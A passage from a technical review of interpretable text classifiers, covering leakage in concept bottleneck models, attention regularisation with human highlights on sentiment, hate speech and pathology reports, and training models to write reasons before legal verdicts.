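The three larger models scored between 0.4 and 2.7 points lower with the bottleneck. The LSTM, a much smaller network, scored almost 16 points higher, which suggests that concept labels can teach a weak model something it wouldn't have learned from the ratings alone.

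In earlier work on images, the three training methods had performed about equally well. Tan and colleagues think joint training helps language models because it aligns the concept values better with the final labels. But that alignment could also be a fault, because a service value that tracks the star rating more closely than the actual quality of service does is no longer measuring only service.

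Tan and colleagues then replaced predicted concept values with correct ones, and the ratings became more accurate, so the final layer does use the concept values. This doesn't show that each value responds to the right words, since the value for service might rise when a review praises only the food. CEBaB allows a direct test of this, by running an edited pair of reviews through the bottleneck and seeing which of the four concept values change. The main tests by Tan and colleagues instead changed values inside the model. They expect bottlenecks to resist cues such as the reviewer's gender better than ordinary classifiers do, but left testing this to future work.

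### What the second decimal place can carry

Suppose two reviews both describe good service. One reviewer gave five stars. The other gave four because the restaurant was overpriced, and price is not among the concepts. A soft bottleneck predicts good service with probability 0.95 for the first review and 0.90 for the second. Both round to "good service", so the concept accuracy is perfect. Now let the final layer choose between five stars and four with this score:

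score for five stars = 100 × (service value − 0.925)

The first review scores 2.5, which corresponds to a 0.92 probability of five stars, and the second scores −2.5, which corresponds to 0.08. The final layer has extracted the complaint about price from a number meant to describe the service.

Joint training favors this split because it lowers the total loss. Predicting 0.95 for both reviews would give a concept loss of 0.051 per review, compared with 0.078 for the split. But without the split, the final layer can do no better than chance between four and five stars, so its loss is 0.69 instead of 0.08. With λ = 1, the split therefore adds 0.03 to the concept loss and takes 0.61 off the rating loss. Raising λ to 23 would make this particular split increase the total loss. But the encoder could then predict 0.951 and 0.949, and a larger weight in the final layer would extract the same information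 with almost no increase in concept loss.

Price is a fair reason for a lower rating, but the gap could just as well have encoded the name of a city or a phrase that one harsh reviewer always uses, and the concept values would have looked the same.

Because of this fault, correcting a concept by hand can produce a wrong rating. If someone reads the four-star review and sets service to 1, its true value, the score rises to 7.5 and the probability of five stars rises above 0.99. A hard bottleneck would have passed on a 1 for both reviews, so its final layer could not have distinguished them.

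Four concepts can carry other information that affects the rating. An ordinary five-star classifier with a linear final layer needs only four numbers from its encoder, because only the differences between its five scores affect the result. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in image models. In several recent designs, the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, so they amount to a single linear step and the concepts drop out of the calculation. These models exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs, even with random strings or terms from Roman law as the concepts. The bottleneck that Tan and colleagues built is less exposed to this problem, because it has a nonlinear step between the layers and is trained on human concept labels.

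### Measuring two kinds of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. In concept-task leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about the final label than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it contains more information about the other concepts than the true one does. For example, the predicted service score might rise with food quality by more than the real link between the two justifies.

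They measure both with mutual information, *I*(*a*, *b*), which is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. The total uncertainty about *b* is its entropy, *H*(*b*). With *ĉ* for a predicted concept:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

inter-concept leakage = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

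If half the reviews were like the first one above and half were like the second, the true service label would give no information about the rating, but the predicted value would determine it, so concept-task leakage would be 1, the maximum.

Parisini and colleagues tested the leakage measures on tables and images. In one experiment on simulated tables, two bottleneck models both predicted about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the labels correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, and the other fell 30 points short. This difference showed up in the leakage scores but not in ordinary accuracy. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

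Hard bottlenecks with independent training scored close to zero on both measures. In soft bottlenecks, a higher λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the final task properly.

A model with zero leakage can still base its concepts on the wrong evidence. Like the classifiers for fair-trial factors, a hard, independently trained bottleneck can learn a shortcut to a concept, for example by predicting good service from praise of the lobster. Measures that use only concept values and labels aren't designed to detect such shortcuts.

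In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) work with images and define leakage more simply, as any accuracy above the best that a model could achieve from the true concepts. This ceiling would be easy to estimate for CEBaB. Four aspects with three possible labels each give only 81 combinations, so a table of the most common rating for each combination would be enough. RoBERTa scored just 0.4 points lower with the bottleneck than without it. Either the four aspects nearly determine the rating, or the bottleneck let other information through. A score above the ceiling would suggest that other information got through. A score below it would do little to rule out leakage, because leakage can also make up for badly predicted concepts.

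### Whether to stop the leak

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem lies in the basic design. Training requires each concept's slot to contain enough information to predict that concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a slot could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

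Their remedy adds a term to the loss that pulls each slot towards a target set by the true concept alone, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

total loss = loss(label) + β × loss(concepts) + γ × (slot − target)²

The two reviews with good service would have the same target, so any gap between their slots is now penalized. A tiny gap would still add only a very small penalty, because the penalty is squared, but the method also adds random noise to each slot, which should mask gaps that small.

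*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues instead that some leakage is worth having, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can be accurate only if information about scales reaches the prediction some other way. On bird photographs, shortening the concept list harmed bottlenecks whose training limits leakage, such as independently trained ones, more than it harmed others. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if correcting the concepts still improves the prediction. To train models to have this property, he proposes also minimising the label loss when all the concepts have their true values.

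This is a good argument if the aim is accuracy. It is much weaker if the aim is a decision that rests on the right evidence, because a developer who permits leakage can't choose what leaks. The leaked information might be price or the reviewer's city. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but points out that they affect every kind of neural network. That is true, but a developer who adopts a bottleneck to prevent shortcuts gains little if it still allows them.

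Skirzyński and colleagues tested incomplete concept lists on pictures of cartoon robots, whose type depends on their body parts. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A standard bottleneck with the right list of concepts reached 92.0% accuracy after the researchers corrected every concept. They then replaced the concept for pointy or flat feet with the six specific foot shapes seen in training, although 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. With this list, the bottleneck reached only 85.7% after all corrections.

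Three other designs could pass extra information around the list of concepts, which might have filled the gap, but none beat the ordinary network. One did represent the missing foot shapes, but in a form its final layer could not use. This was a hard test of leakage because the missing shapes never appeared in training. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is mainly about information that is missing from the list but present in the training images, so these results don't refute it, though they make it look less general.

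The same experiments produced a simple way to detect leakage. When software had chosen or labelled the concepts, correcting a model's concept predictions usually lowered its accuracy, in one case from 71.9% to 53.6%. The researchers then gave each model its own predictions back, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy dropped by about as much even though no answer had changed, because the models had been relying on the decimals that rounding removed. A developer could run this check on a bottleneck for text without any new annotation.

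### Decisions that bypass the concepts

A low leakage score can also mean that a model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. An energy-based bottleneck in the robot benchmark detects concepts from an encoding of the image and, until someone corrects a concept, predicts the label from that same encoding. Information doesn't have to leak through the concept values, because the model can predict the label without them, much as it can with an auxiliary head.

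*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which uses the bird photographs, separates these two faults by training new classifiers on a model's concept predictions:

bypass gap = model's own accuracy − accuracy of a new classifier given the predicted values

encoding gap = accuracy of that classifier − accuracy of one given the rounded values

The bypass gap is large when a model relies on information outside its concepts, while a large encoding gap means that the decimals in the concept values carry extra information. Suppose a restaurant model is 71% accurate, a new classifier using its predicted concept values is 70% accurate, and another using the rounded values is 60% accurate. The bypass gap is one percentage point and the encoding gap is ten, so the concept layer carries nearly everything the decision uses, but much of that information is lost when the values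 are rounded to the labels a person would read.

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe a model called CLARITY in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* and test it on CEBaB and four other datasets. CLARITY selects passages, turns them into concepts and predicts the label from the concepts. But an optional connection also sends the encoder's raw output to the final layer. When that connection is on, the model may predict the label from the raw output without relying on the concepts.

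### When the concept is the shortcut

Even a perfect bottleneck can rely on a concept that should not count. The quality of the food is a good reason for a rating, while the mere fact that a review mentions food is not. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, tested whether ordinary classifiers learn the second kind of link. (They are a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who planted words such as "honestly".) By "concept" they mean a topic that a text mentions. For two labels, they measure the bias towards a topic like this:

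bias = [accuracy on positive texts with the topic − accuracy on positive texts without it] − [the same difference for negative texts]

A positive score means that mentioning the topic pushes the model towards a positive answer. For star ratings, the score is an average over all pairs of ratings.

They took the CEBaB training data, removed every review that mentioned food and had three stars or fewer, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the rest. The bias towards food rose from −0.71 to 14.94 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 74.12% to 58.14% on reviews that mention food, and from 69.48% to 61.17% on other reviews. Having fewer training examples may explain some of the loss in accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why the errors lean towards high ratings.

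The imbalance was sometimes already in the data. On ordinary film reviews, where texts that mention music are mostly positive, the bias was 12.07 points. Masking the ten words most closely tied to music reduced it only to 8.28, so the bias didn't depend on those words alone. Having ChatGPT add the topic to existing texts without changing their sentiment worked better. In one example, it inserted a sentence about a small café into a negative review of a zoo. Across eight topics in reviews of shoes, films and businesses, rebalancing the data this way cut the average size of the bias from 4.90 to 2.74 points and raised average accuracy on texts that mention the topic from 79.24% to 80.38%.

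One advantage of a bottleneck is that a person can see how much weight the final layer gives a listed concept, such as "mentions food", and object to it. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* turns this into a procedure called CBDebug. An expert reviews the concepts behind the model's decisions and removes those that shouldn't matter. The developer then retrains the model on data rebalanced so that the removed concepts no longer predict the label.

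The second step is necessary because deleting a concept doesn't delete the information. The predicted value for price may also differ between reviews that mention food and reviews that don't, and the final layer can use that difference instead. CBDebug did significantly better than other concept-based methods when the mix of groups in the data changed. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the fuller account of the method, adds that models that discover their own concepts are especially likely to pick up spurious ones. Those concepts are easy to spot, but when people choose the concepts, a shortcut can be harder to notice because it can affect the predicted value of a concept that looks legitimate.

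### Training on the effect of a concept

Concept labels indicate whether the food was good. An edited pair of reviews also shows how the rating should change when the food gets worse, and some methods train directly on that change.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) starts from a finished rating model and trains a second network, the proxy, to imitate it. One version reserves part of the proxy's internal vector for each aspect. To predict how bad food would change the lobster review's rating, it replaces the food part of the vector with that of another review with bad food, keeps the rest and computes a new rating. The training loss compares this rating with the one the original model gives when the review's text is edited to make the food bad. CEBaB's human edits supply 19,684 training pairs. Where no edits exist, the method can use a different review that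 has the desired combination of aspect labels.

The proxies predicted the effects of edits better than earlier explanation methods did, and the best of them rated reviews about as accurately as the model they imitated. But a proxy also learns the original model's mistakes. If BERT overestimates the effect of service on a rating by almost half a star, a faithful proxy will too. A model meant to weigh service correctly would have to be trained on the ratings that people gave the edited reviews.

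Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does take its targets from outside the model. Developers write down a rule or a small causal model of how the decision should work and assign each of its variables to a part of the network's vector. Training then swaps parts between examples:

loss = loss(output for review A with the food part from review B, rating that the rule gives to A with B's food)

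A network that doesn't use the food part can't satisfy this loss, however well it predicts the food label. On three tasks, including one in natural language inference, the method did better than adding auxiliary tasks or extra training examples.

Swapping doesn't guarantee that the food part is about food. If good food and polite waiters always went together in the training reviews, the encoder could fill that part with information about the waiter, and every swap would still change the rating as the rule requires. A human edit that changes the lobster from good to bad but leaves the waiter polite would expose the mistake, because the food part would stay the same when it should change. A substitute review can expose it only if someone has already written about a bad meal with good service.

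## Reviews, hate speech and cancer reports: training on highlighted evidence

A concept label identifies a piece of evidence, such as good service, while a highlight marks the words that express it. The usual way to train a classifier on highlights is attention regularisation, which adds a second loss that pulls the model's attention towards the marked words.

### How the attention loss works

BERT places a special marker before the first word of every text, and its classification layer reads only the vector at that position. The words' attention weights for this vector are never negative and add up to 1. Attention regularisation compares them with target weights derived from the highlight:

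total loss = loss(label) + λ × (1/*n*) × sum over all *n* words of (attention weight − target weight)²

Suppose a person highlights "dull" and "lifeless" in the negative review "A dull and lifeless film". Each highlighted word gets a target of 0.5, and the other three get 0.

| | A | dull | and | lifeless | film | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | |
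| Early in training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| Late in training | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Because the attention weights add up to 1, putting more weight on the highlighted words leaves less for the other words, including any that act as shortcuts.

In *Right for the right reasons* (2017), Ross and two co-authors proposed the general idea of training a model's explanations. Their loss penalised a network for being sensitive to the wrong parts of its input. In 2022, Stacey and two co-authors supervised attention in models for natural language inference and reported higher accuracy, both on the dataset they had trained on and on others. Researchers who reported such gains usually credited them to greater reliance on the words people consider relevant. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), Ferreira, Titov and Aziz point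 out that nobody had checked this claim carefully.

### Random words as a control

If highlights help because they mark the right evidence, marking arbitrary words shouldn't help. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by training the model to attend to random words instead. For each training text, they picked as many random words as there were highlighted ones, using unhighlighted words where possible.

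They used three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, detecting hate speech in social media posts, and deciding whether a comment is for or against a given topic. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, on 100, 200 or 500 texts and on the full datasets, with five versions of the attention loss. The table shows BERT's F1 scores, in percent, on long film reviews from IMDb. The last two columns give averages over the five versions.

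| Training reviews | No attention loss | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 62 | 55 |
| 200 | 48 | 66 | 64 |
| 500 | 74 | 89 | 87 |
| 1,472 | 92 | 93 | 91 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, the attention loss raised the score by 13 to 18 points, and highlighting random words produced nearly all of that gain. Human highlights scored higher in every row, so they may add something, but the individual results are erratic. With 500 reviews, human highlights scored 92 and random words 80 under a squared-error loss, but under an absolute-error loss human highlights scored 81 and random words 92.

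The large gains are also partly due to a weak baseline. Ordinary BERT's score of 74 has a standard deviation of 16 points over three runs, so at least one run went badly. For training on 100 short review snippets from a collection called SST, an automatic search chose a learning rate for ordinary BERT at least 200 times smaller than for any version with an attention loss. At that rate, a model barely changes in the few dozen training steps that 100 texts allow.

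Herrewijnen and colleagues think the attention loss works mostly as noise. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training texts, and a second, partly arbitrary constraint on its weights makes those details harder to fit. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models with an attention loss did not overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the targets were human highlights or random words.

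A loss that spread attention evenly over all the words did about as well as no attention loss, so not every constraint on attention helps. The shuffling experiment shows that the attention loss hinders memorisation, but not that this caused the higher scores on real labels. That is still a reasonable guess, because the gains were largest where training texts were few and easy to memorise.

### Exclamation marks for praise, question marks for blame

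Shortcuts survive partly because models memorise the exceptions, so hindering memorisation might also weaken shortcuts. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested the effect on shortcuts by planting a cue in a set of 500 IMDb reviews. They altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of the reviews without changing the sentiment. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative ones.

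They tested each model on three sets of reviews: one with the same cue, one with unaltered punctuation, and one with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews were full of question marks. The random words never included the planted punctuation, because that would have trained the model to attend to the shortcut. BERT scored 99% or 100% on the first set under every kind of training. Its F1 scores on the other two sets appear below, again averaged over the five attention losses.

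| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No attention loss | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unaltered | 89 | 89 | 88 |
| 25% | Reversed | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 50% | Unaltered | 83 | 83 | 79 |
| 50% | Reversed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 75% | Unaltered | 55 | 77 | 60 |
| 75% | Reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cue was strongest, with 75% of the reviews altered, human highlights raised the score on unaltered reviews by 22 points, while random words raised it by 5. The best version used the squared-error loss and reached 83. So noise can't explain the whole improvement, and it mattered here which words the model learned to attend to.

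The likely reason is that the attention loss keeps training BERT after the label loss has mostly stopped. Once BERT has learned the punctuation cue, only the 125 unaltered reviews, like the exceptions among the tribunal letters, do much to train it to use the words. Its score of 55 is about the same as its score after training on 100 clean reviews. The attention loss doesn't depend on whether the predicted label is right, so it continues to train BERT to attend to words of praise and blame in all 500 reviews.

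But the highlights gave BERT a second source of evidence without removing the punctuation shortcut, and on reversed reviews it still followed the punctuation almost every time. The arithmetic in the example of the police district and the violent robbery allows this result, because the shortcut can still outweigh the right evidence whenever the two conflict, even after the right evidence gains weight.

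When Herrewijnen and colleagues raised λ far above its usual value, with half the reviews altered, scores on reversed reviews improved clearly with human highlights. A developer who didn't already suspect the cue would have trouble finding that setting, because λ is usually chosen by accuracy on held-out texts. If those texts contain the same cue, accuracy is nearly perfect whatever λ is.

DeBERTa was less susceptible to the cue, but its gains depended on the choice of loss. With 75% of the reviews altered, DeBERTa trained without an attention loss scored 5% on reversed reviews. Adding the absolute-error loss raised this to 37% with human highlights and 20% with random words. For three of the other four losses, human highlights and random words gave the same score, 6% or 8%.

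The planted cue was also easy for highlights to exclude, because punctuation is separate from the words that express an opinion. If the shortcut is an actor's name and people highlight "Streep is wonderful", the training target directs the model's attention to the name as well as to the evidence.

### Attention that moves without the decision

Attribution methods, which estimate what a model relied on, gave less encouraging results. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured agreement with highlights as the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, so 0.5 is chance. In BERT models trained on all 6,541 SST snippets, supervision with human highlights raised the agreement of attention weights from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83. The agreement of SHAP scores for the same models fell slightly, from 0.64 to between 0.60 and 0.62.

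On the long IMDb reviews, supervision barely changed even attention. Agreement was 0.64 without supervision and between 0.63 and 0.70 with it. This may be because the researchers gave unhighlighted words some of the target weight too, with each highlighted word getting about 2.7 times as much as each unhighlighted one. In an average snippet, 10 of the 22 words (or word fragments) are highlighted, and together they get 69% of the target weight. In an average IMDb review, 33 of 489 are highlighted, and they get 16%.

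Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP might be too insensitive to detect a real change in the model. Ferreira and colleagues had already addressed much of this objection by using several attribution methods and showing that the methods can detect a change. They used SST to train a version of RoBERTa designed for long texts, with 15 runs for each kind of training. They supervised either the last layer's attention or a measure that covers the whole network. One such measure, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the final vector.

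They also tried a stricter form of training, which minimises the label loss while keeping the attention loss close to the lowest value the model can reach. With the ordinary weighted sum, the attention loss can stay high if that lowers the label loss.

The table's first four numeric columns show agreement with the highlights, where 50 is chance. Input × gradient and DecompX are also attribution methods. The last two columns show F1 scores on SST and on a separate collection of full-length film reviews.

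| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Last layer, ordinary | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Last layer, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Supervising the last layer changed almost nothing except that layer's attention. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as the model hacking the loss. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "dull" also carries information from the rest of the sentence, so a model can attend to that position and still use information from a punctuation mark elsewhere in the sentence.

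The bottom row is evidence against the objection that the methods are too insensitive to detect a change. Every method showed a large change when the researchers strictly supervised the whole network, so the lack of change in the two rows above probably reflects the models and not the methods. But this strict supervision also lowered F1 on both collections and on three other sets of reviews.

So the models that relied most on highlighted words classified unfamiliar reviews worse, but this doesn't show that relying on the right evidence hurts accuracy. An algorithm had derived the SST highlights from ratings of individual phrases, and it may have missed words that matter. The unfamiliar texts were also all reviews, mostly of films, in which cues such as an actor's name could still predict the rating, and none of the test sets had a cue that pointed to the wrong rating.

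The gain in the second row, from 91.0 to 93.1, needs another explanation. Ferreira and colleagues found that the attention loss mainly prevented bad runs, and the standard deviation across the 15 runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. This fits the idea that the attention loss limits overfitting. Agreement with highlights didn't predict which runs would do well on unfamiliar reviews. These results come from one task and one pre-trained model.

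### Better agreement on hate speech

More recent results on hate speech look better at first sight. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised a single attention head in one of BERT's middle layers, using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. One measure of agreement with human highlights, which counts a highlight as found if the overlap exceeds half, rose from 0.13 for ordinary BERT to 0.54, while macro-F1 rose only from 67.4 to 68.2.

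They conclude that the model learns to focus on the same evidence as the annotators. This is true of the supervised head, but BERT has 144 heads, and the measure of agreement uses the one that the loss trained to match the annotators. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.42, slightly less than the 0.45 for ordinary BERT. If the model depended more on those words than ordinary BERT did, the drop should have been larger.

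Mentions of minorities can act as a shortcut here, as on CivilComments, so Eilertsen and colleagues also measured how well the model separates toxic posts from normal ones when both mention an identity group. The model scored 71.4, where 50 is chance, and ordinary BERT scored 76.2. An earlier BERT with supervised attention had reached 80.7, although its attention agreed with the highlights slightly less than ordinary BERT's did. In these results, closer agreement with annotators evidently didn't bring more resistance to this shortcut.

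Two other scores also rose. The score for ranking toxic posts that mention a group above normal posts that don't rose from 75.7 to 83.5. The score for ranking toxic posts that don't mention a group above normal posts that do rose slightly, from 70.9 to 71.8. Simply treating mentions of groups as toxic could raise the first score, but it would lower the second. The figures for the older models come from earlier papers, which may have used different test posts, so small differences mean little.

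### No reliable gain across tasks and models

A few positive results on one dataset could be luck, and a broader comparison suggests that some are. Kamp and colleagues tested attention regularisation on 14 tasks from six datasets. The tasks included classifying sentiment, hate speech and sentence pairs, recognising arguments, and detecting names or grammatical phrases. They used BERT, its 2024 successor ModernBERT, and two small models that process text from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

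The average score rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model. Resampling the three runs of each combination showed a consistent improvement in only about ten, five of them for BERT and none for GPT-Neo.

BERT's best result came from deciding whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Highlights raised its F1 by about 1% on topics that appeared in training and by 14% on new topics. Models tend to take the shortcut of learning the vocabulary of particular topics in this task, and highlighting the argumentative parts of a sentence could plausibly counteract that. But none of the other three models gained on new topics.

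For the hate speech posts, Kamp and colleagues built one set of highlights from the words that all annotators had marked and another from the words that at least one had marked. The second set was larger and noisier because it included words the annotators disagreed on, but it mostly gave better results.

Sufficiency scores were sometimes strongly misleading about which highlights were useful, although Kamp and colleagues had hoped the scores would identify them. On arguments about new topics, the regularised BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest, even though higher scores are supposed to mean less informative highlights.

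Some of that gap follows from how the score is defined. A score of 0.6 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the whole text, so it classifies the text correctly. A score of −0.6 is possible only if that probability is at most 0.4, which with two labels means a wrong answer. The scores come from the ordinary model, but the regularised one presumably gets many of the same texts right or wrong. The result is a good reason not to select highlights by sufficiency, but it is weak evidence about whether a model learns more from informative highlights.

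### Marked passages in cancer reports

Highlights also cost money that a developer could instead spend on labelling more texts. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two options on an unusually large scale. The task was to read a pathology report and identify which of 69 parts of the body a cancer had started in.

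The highlights came from quality control at American cancer registries. Software had coded the reports, and specialists reviewed about 10% of them. A specialist who disagreed with the software's diagnosis entered the correct one and highlighted the passage that supported it. The training set contained 87,252 reports with 96,679 highlights. On average, a highlight was about 14 words long and covered 4% of its report.

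Metzner and colleagues added each highlight to the training data as a short text of its own, with the same label as the report. A phrase like "carcinoma of the left breast" became a training example for breast cancer. This was meant to link the evidence to the label directly, without noise. They didn't use the highlights as attention targets, because that had given worse results in preliminary experiments.

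They tested a model pre-trained on medical records, both in its standard form and with extra attention over phrases. The figures are in percent.

| Training data | Standard, accuracy | Standard, macro-F1 | Phrase version, accuracy | Phrase version, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| Plus 96,679 highlights | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
| Plus 94,176 highlights, least sufficient removed | 89.0 | 58.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
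| Plus 96,679 more reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |

Training on more reports gave the best results throughout, so Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who wants accuracy to label new documents instead of highlighting old ones. The evidence for this is strong for the standard version, where extra reports raised macro-F1 by 4.4 points and all the highlights together raised it by 0.4. It is weaker for the phrase version, where the difference is less than a point.

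The comparison matches the number of items but not the work needed to produce them. To label a new report, someone must read several hundred words and decide on a diagnosis. A specialist who has just done that can mark the decisive passage with little extra effort, and Metzner and colleagues agree that annotating the diagnosis and the passage together gives the most benefit for the effort.

The highlights helped only when there were many and they covered all the types of cancer. When the researchers added just 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for ten common cancers, overall performance generally fell, and the results for individual cancers followed no pattern. The standard version's F1 for kidney cancer was 52.1 with no highlights, then 52.2, 55.4 and 43.2 as the number grew. Although Metzner and colleagues call these conditions low-resource, the model still had all 87,252 labelled reports, so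 the experiment can't show whether highlights help a developer who has only a few hundred labelled texts.

Highlights may have added so little because the standard version could learn almost as well without the highlighted text. The researchers trained it on reports from which they had deleted every passage a specialist had highlighted as decisive, including exact repeats. Its accuracy on complete reports was 88.1%, compared with 88.5% after training on complete reports. Training on the highlights alone gave 80.1%.

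One harmless explanation is that a pathology report states the diagnosis several times in different words. But the model may also be using shortcuts, such as a laboratory's standard phrases. Metzner and colleagues raised the possibility of spurious correlations but didn't test for them. They evaluated explanations mainly by how much the model's attention overlapped with the highlights. This overlap was highest after training on reports and highlights together, though with one of the two attention mechanisms, extra reports raised it about as much.

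### Penalising wrong reasons and teaching right ones

The weak results may come from how researchers have used highlights rather than from the information in them. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that earlier methods, including the one from 2017, penalise a model for using the wrong reasons without teaching it the right ones. Nobody can list every wrong reason in advance. If developers know about a spurious cue, removing it from the data is simpler than penalising the model for using it.

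They also object to adding the two losses together. The label loss may push a weight up while the explanation loss pushes it down, so the weight hardly moves, or training may end in a poor compromise between the two. This is most likely when a shortcut predicts the labels well, because dropping it raises the label loss.

Their alternative works on images and alternates between two steps:

1. The network learns from the labels in the ordinary way, and this step adjusts all its weights.
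2. The researchers blank out everything except the highlighted region and run the result through the network's feature extractor. They then train one extra layer, placed after the extractor, to make the features of the whole image resemble those of the highlighted region. This step leaves all the other weights alone.

The second step gives the network a positive example of what to extract. In one experiment, cartoon foxes and cats differed only in whether their heads were triangles or circles. After training on 50 pictures, the networks had to classify the head shapes without the bodies. A network trained on labels alone was right 58.7% of the time, one trained with the 2017 penalty 61.6%, and one trained with the new method 77.2%. With 1,000 training pictures, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. The new method also did best on clean test images when the researchers had added squares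 to the training images whose colour or position served as a shortcut.

The two approaches differ less than Tao and Shokri suggest. A highlight that covers all the right evidence also marks everything else as wrong, so both can start from the same annotation. But a network can satisfy a penalty on its sensitivity to the background by becoming less sensitive to the whole image, including the part that matters. It can't satisfy the new loss that way, because that loss requires the features of the highlighted region to be present. Tao and Shokri accept that their method doesn't force the network to use only those features.

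Attention regularisation is supposed to both encourage right reasons and penalise wrong ones, since attention taken from one word has to go to another. In practice, it does this only in the layers that the loss supervises. The adversarial method that Santosh and colleagues tried on human rights cases comes closer to penalising wrong reasons alone, and its small gains in agreement with lawyers are consistent with Tao and Shokri's argument.

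It is unknown whether the new method would work on text. The experiments tested small networks on two sets of drawings and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. A beak in a picture is the same evidence whatever surrounds it, but the meaning of a highlighted phrase can depend on an unmarked "not" three words earlier. A method that makes the whole text resemble its highlight would then teach the model to ignore the negation.

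Tao and Shokri's cost estimate is more favourable to highlights than the experience with cancer reports. Their method needed between a third and a tenth as many images to reach a given accuracy, with the largest reductions for very small training sets. They price a label at 1.2 cents and a box around the evidence at 3.6 cents. An image with both costs 4.8 cents, as much as four labelled images, so the boxes would save money if they cut the number of images tenfold, but not threefold.

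## Legal judgments: training models to write reasons before the verdict

A highlight shows where the evidence is, but not why it determines the label. Courts explain this in writing, and a language model can be trained to do the same by reading the facts, writing reasons and then giving a verdict. Written reasons can cover facts, rules and exceptions that a predefined list of factors omits. But this training does not control how much the verdict depends on the reasons.

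### How a verdict can ignore the reasons before it

A verdict that comes after the reasons can depend on them, on the case description or on both. Suppose a model reads about the defendant who stole valuables from a dormitory and attacked the person who caught him. It writes that he used violence to escape, then gives "robbery" a probability of 0.95. An experimenter can keep the case description the same, change the written reasons to say that he left peacefully, and let the model continue. If the probability of robbery falls to 0.20, the charge depends heavily on the reasons. If it falls only to 0.93, the charge depends almost entirely on the case description. That isn't always a fault, since a sensible reader would also distrust reasons that contradict the case.

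A verdict that follows closely from the written reasons can still depend on a shortcut. A cue such as the police district can lead the model to write about an attack, and the model can then infer robbery from what it wrote.

The order of the reasons and the label also matters, because reasons written after the label can't affect it. Training on those reasons can still improve the label, but only by changing the model's weights, as training an auxiliary head does.

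### Planted cues, with and without explanations

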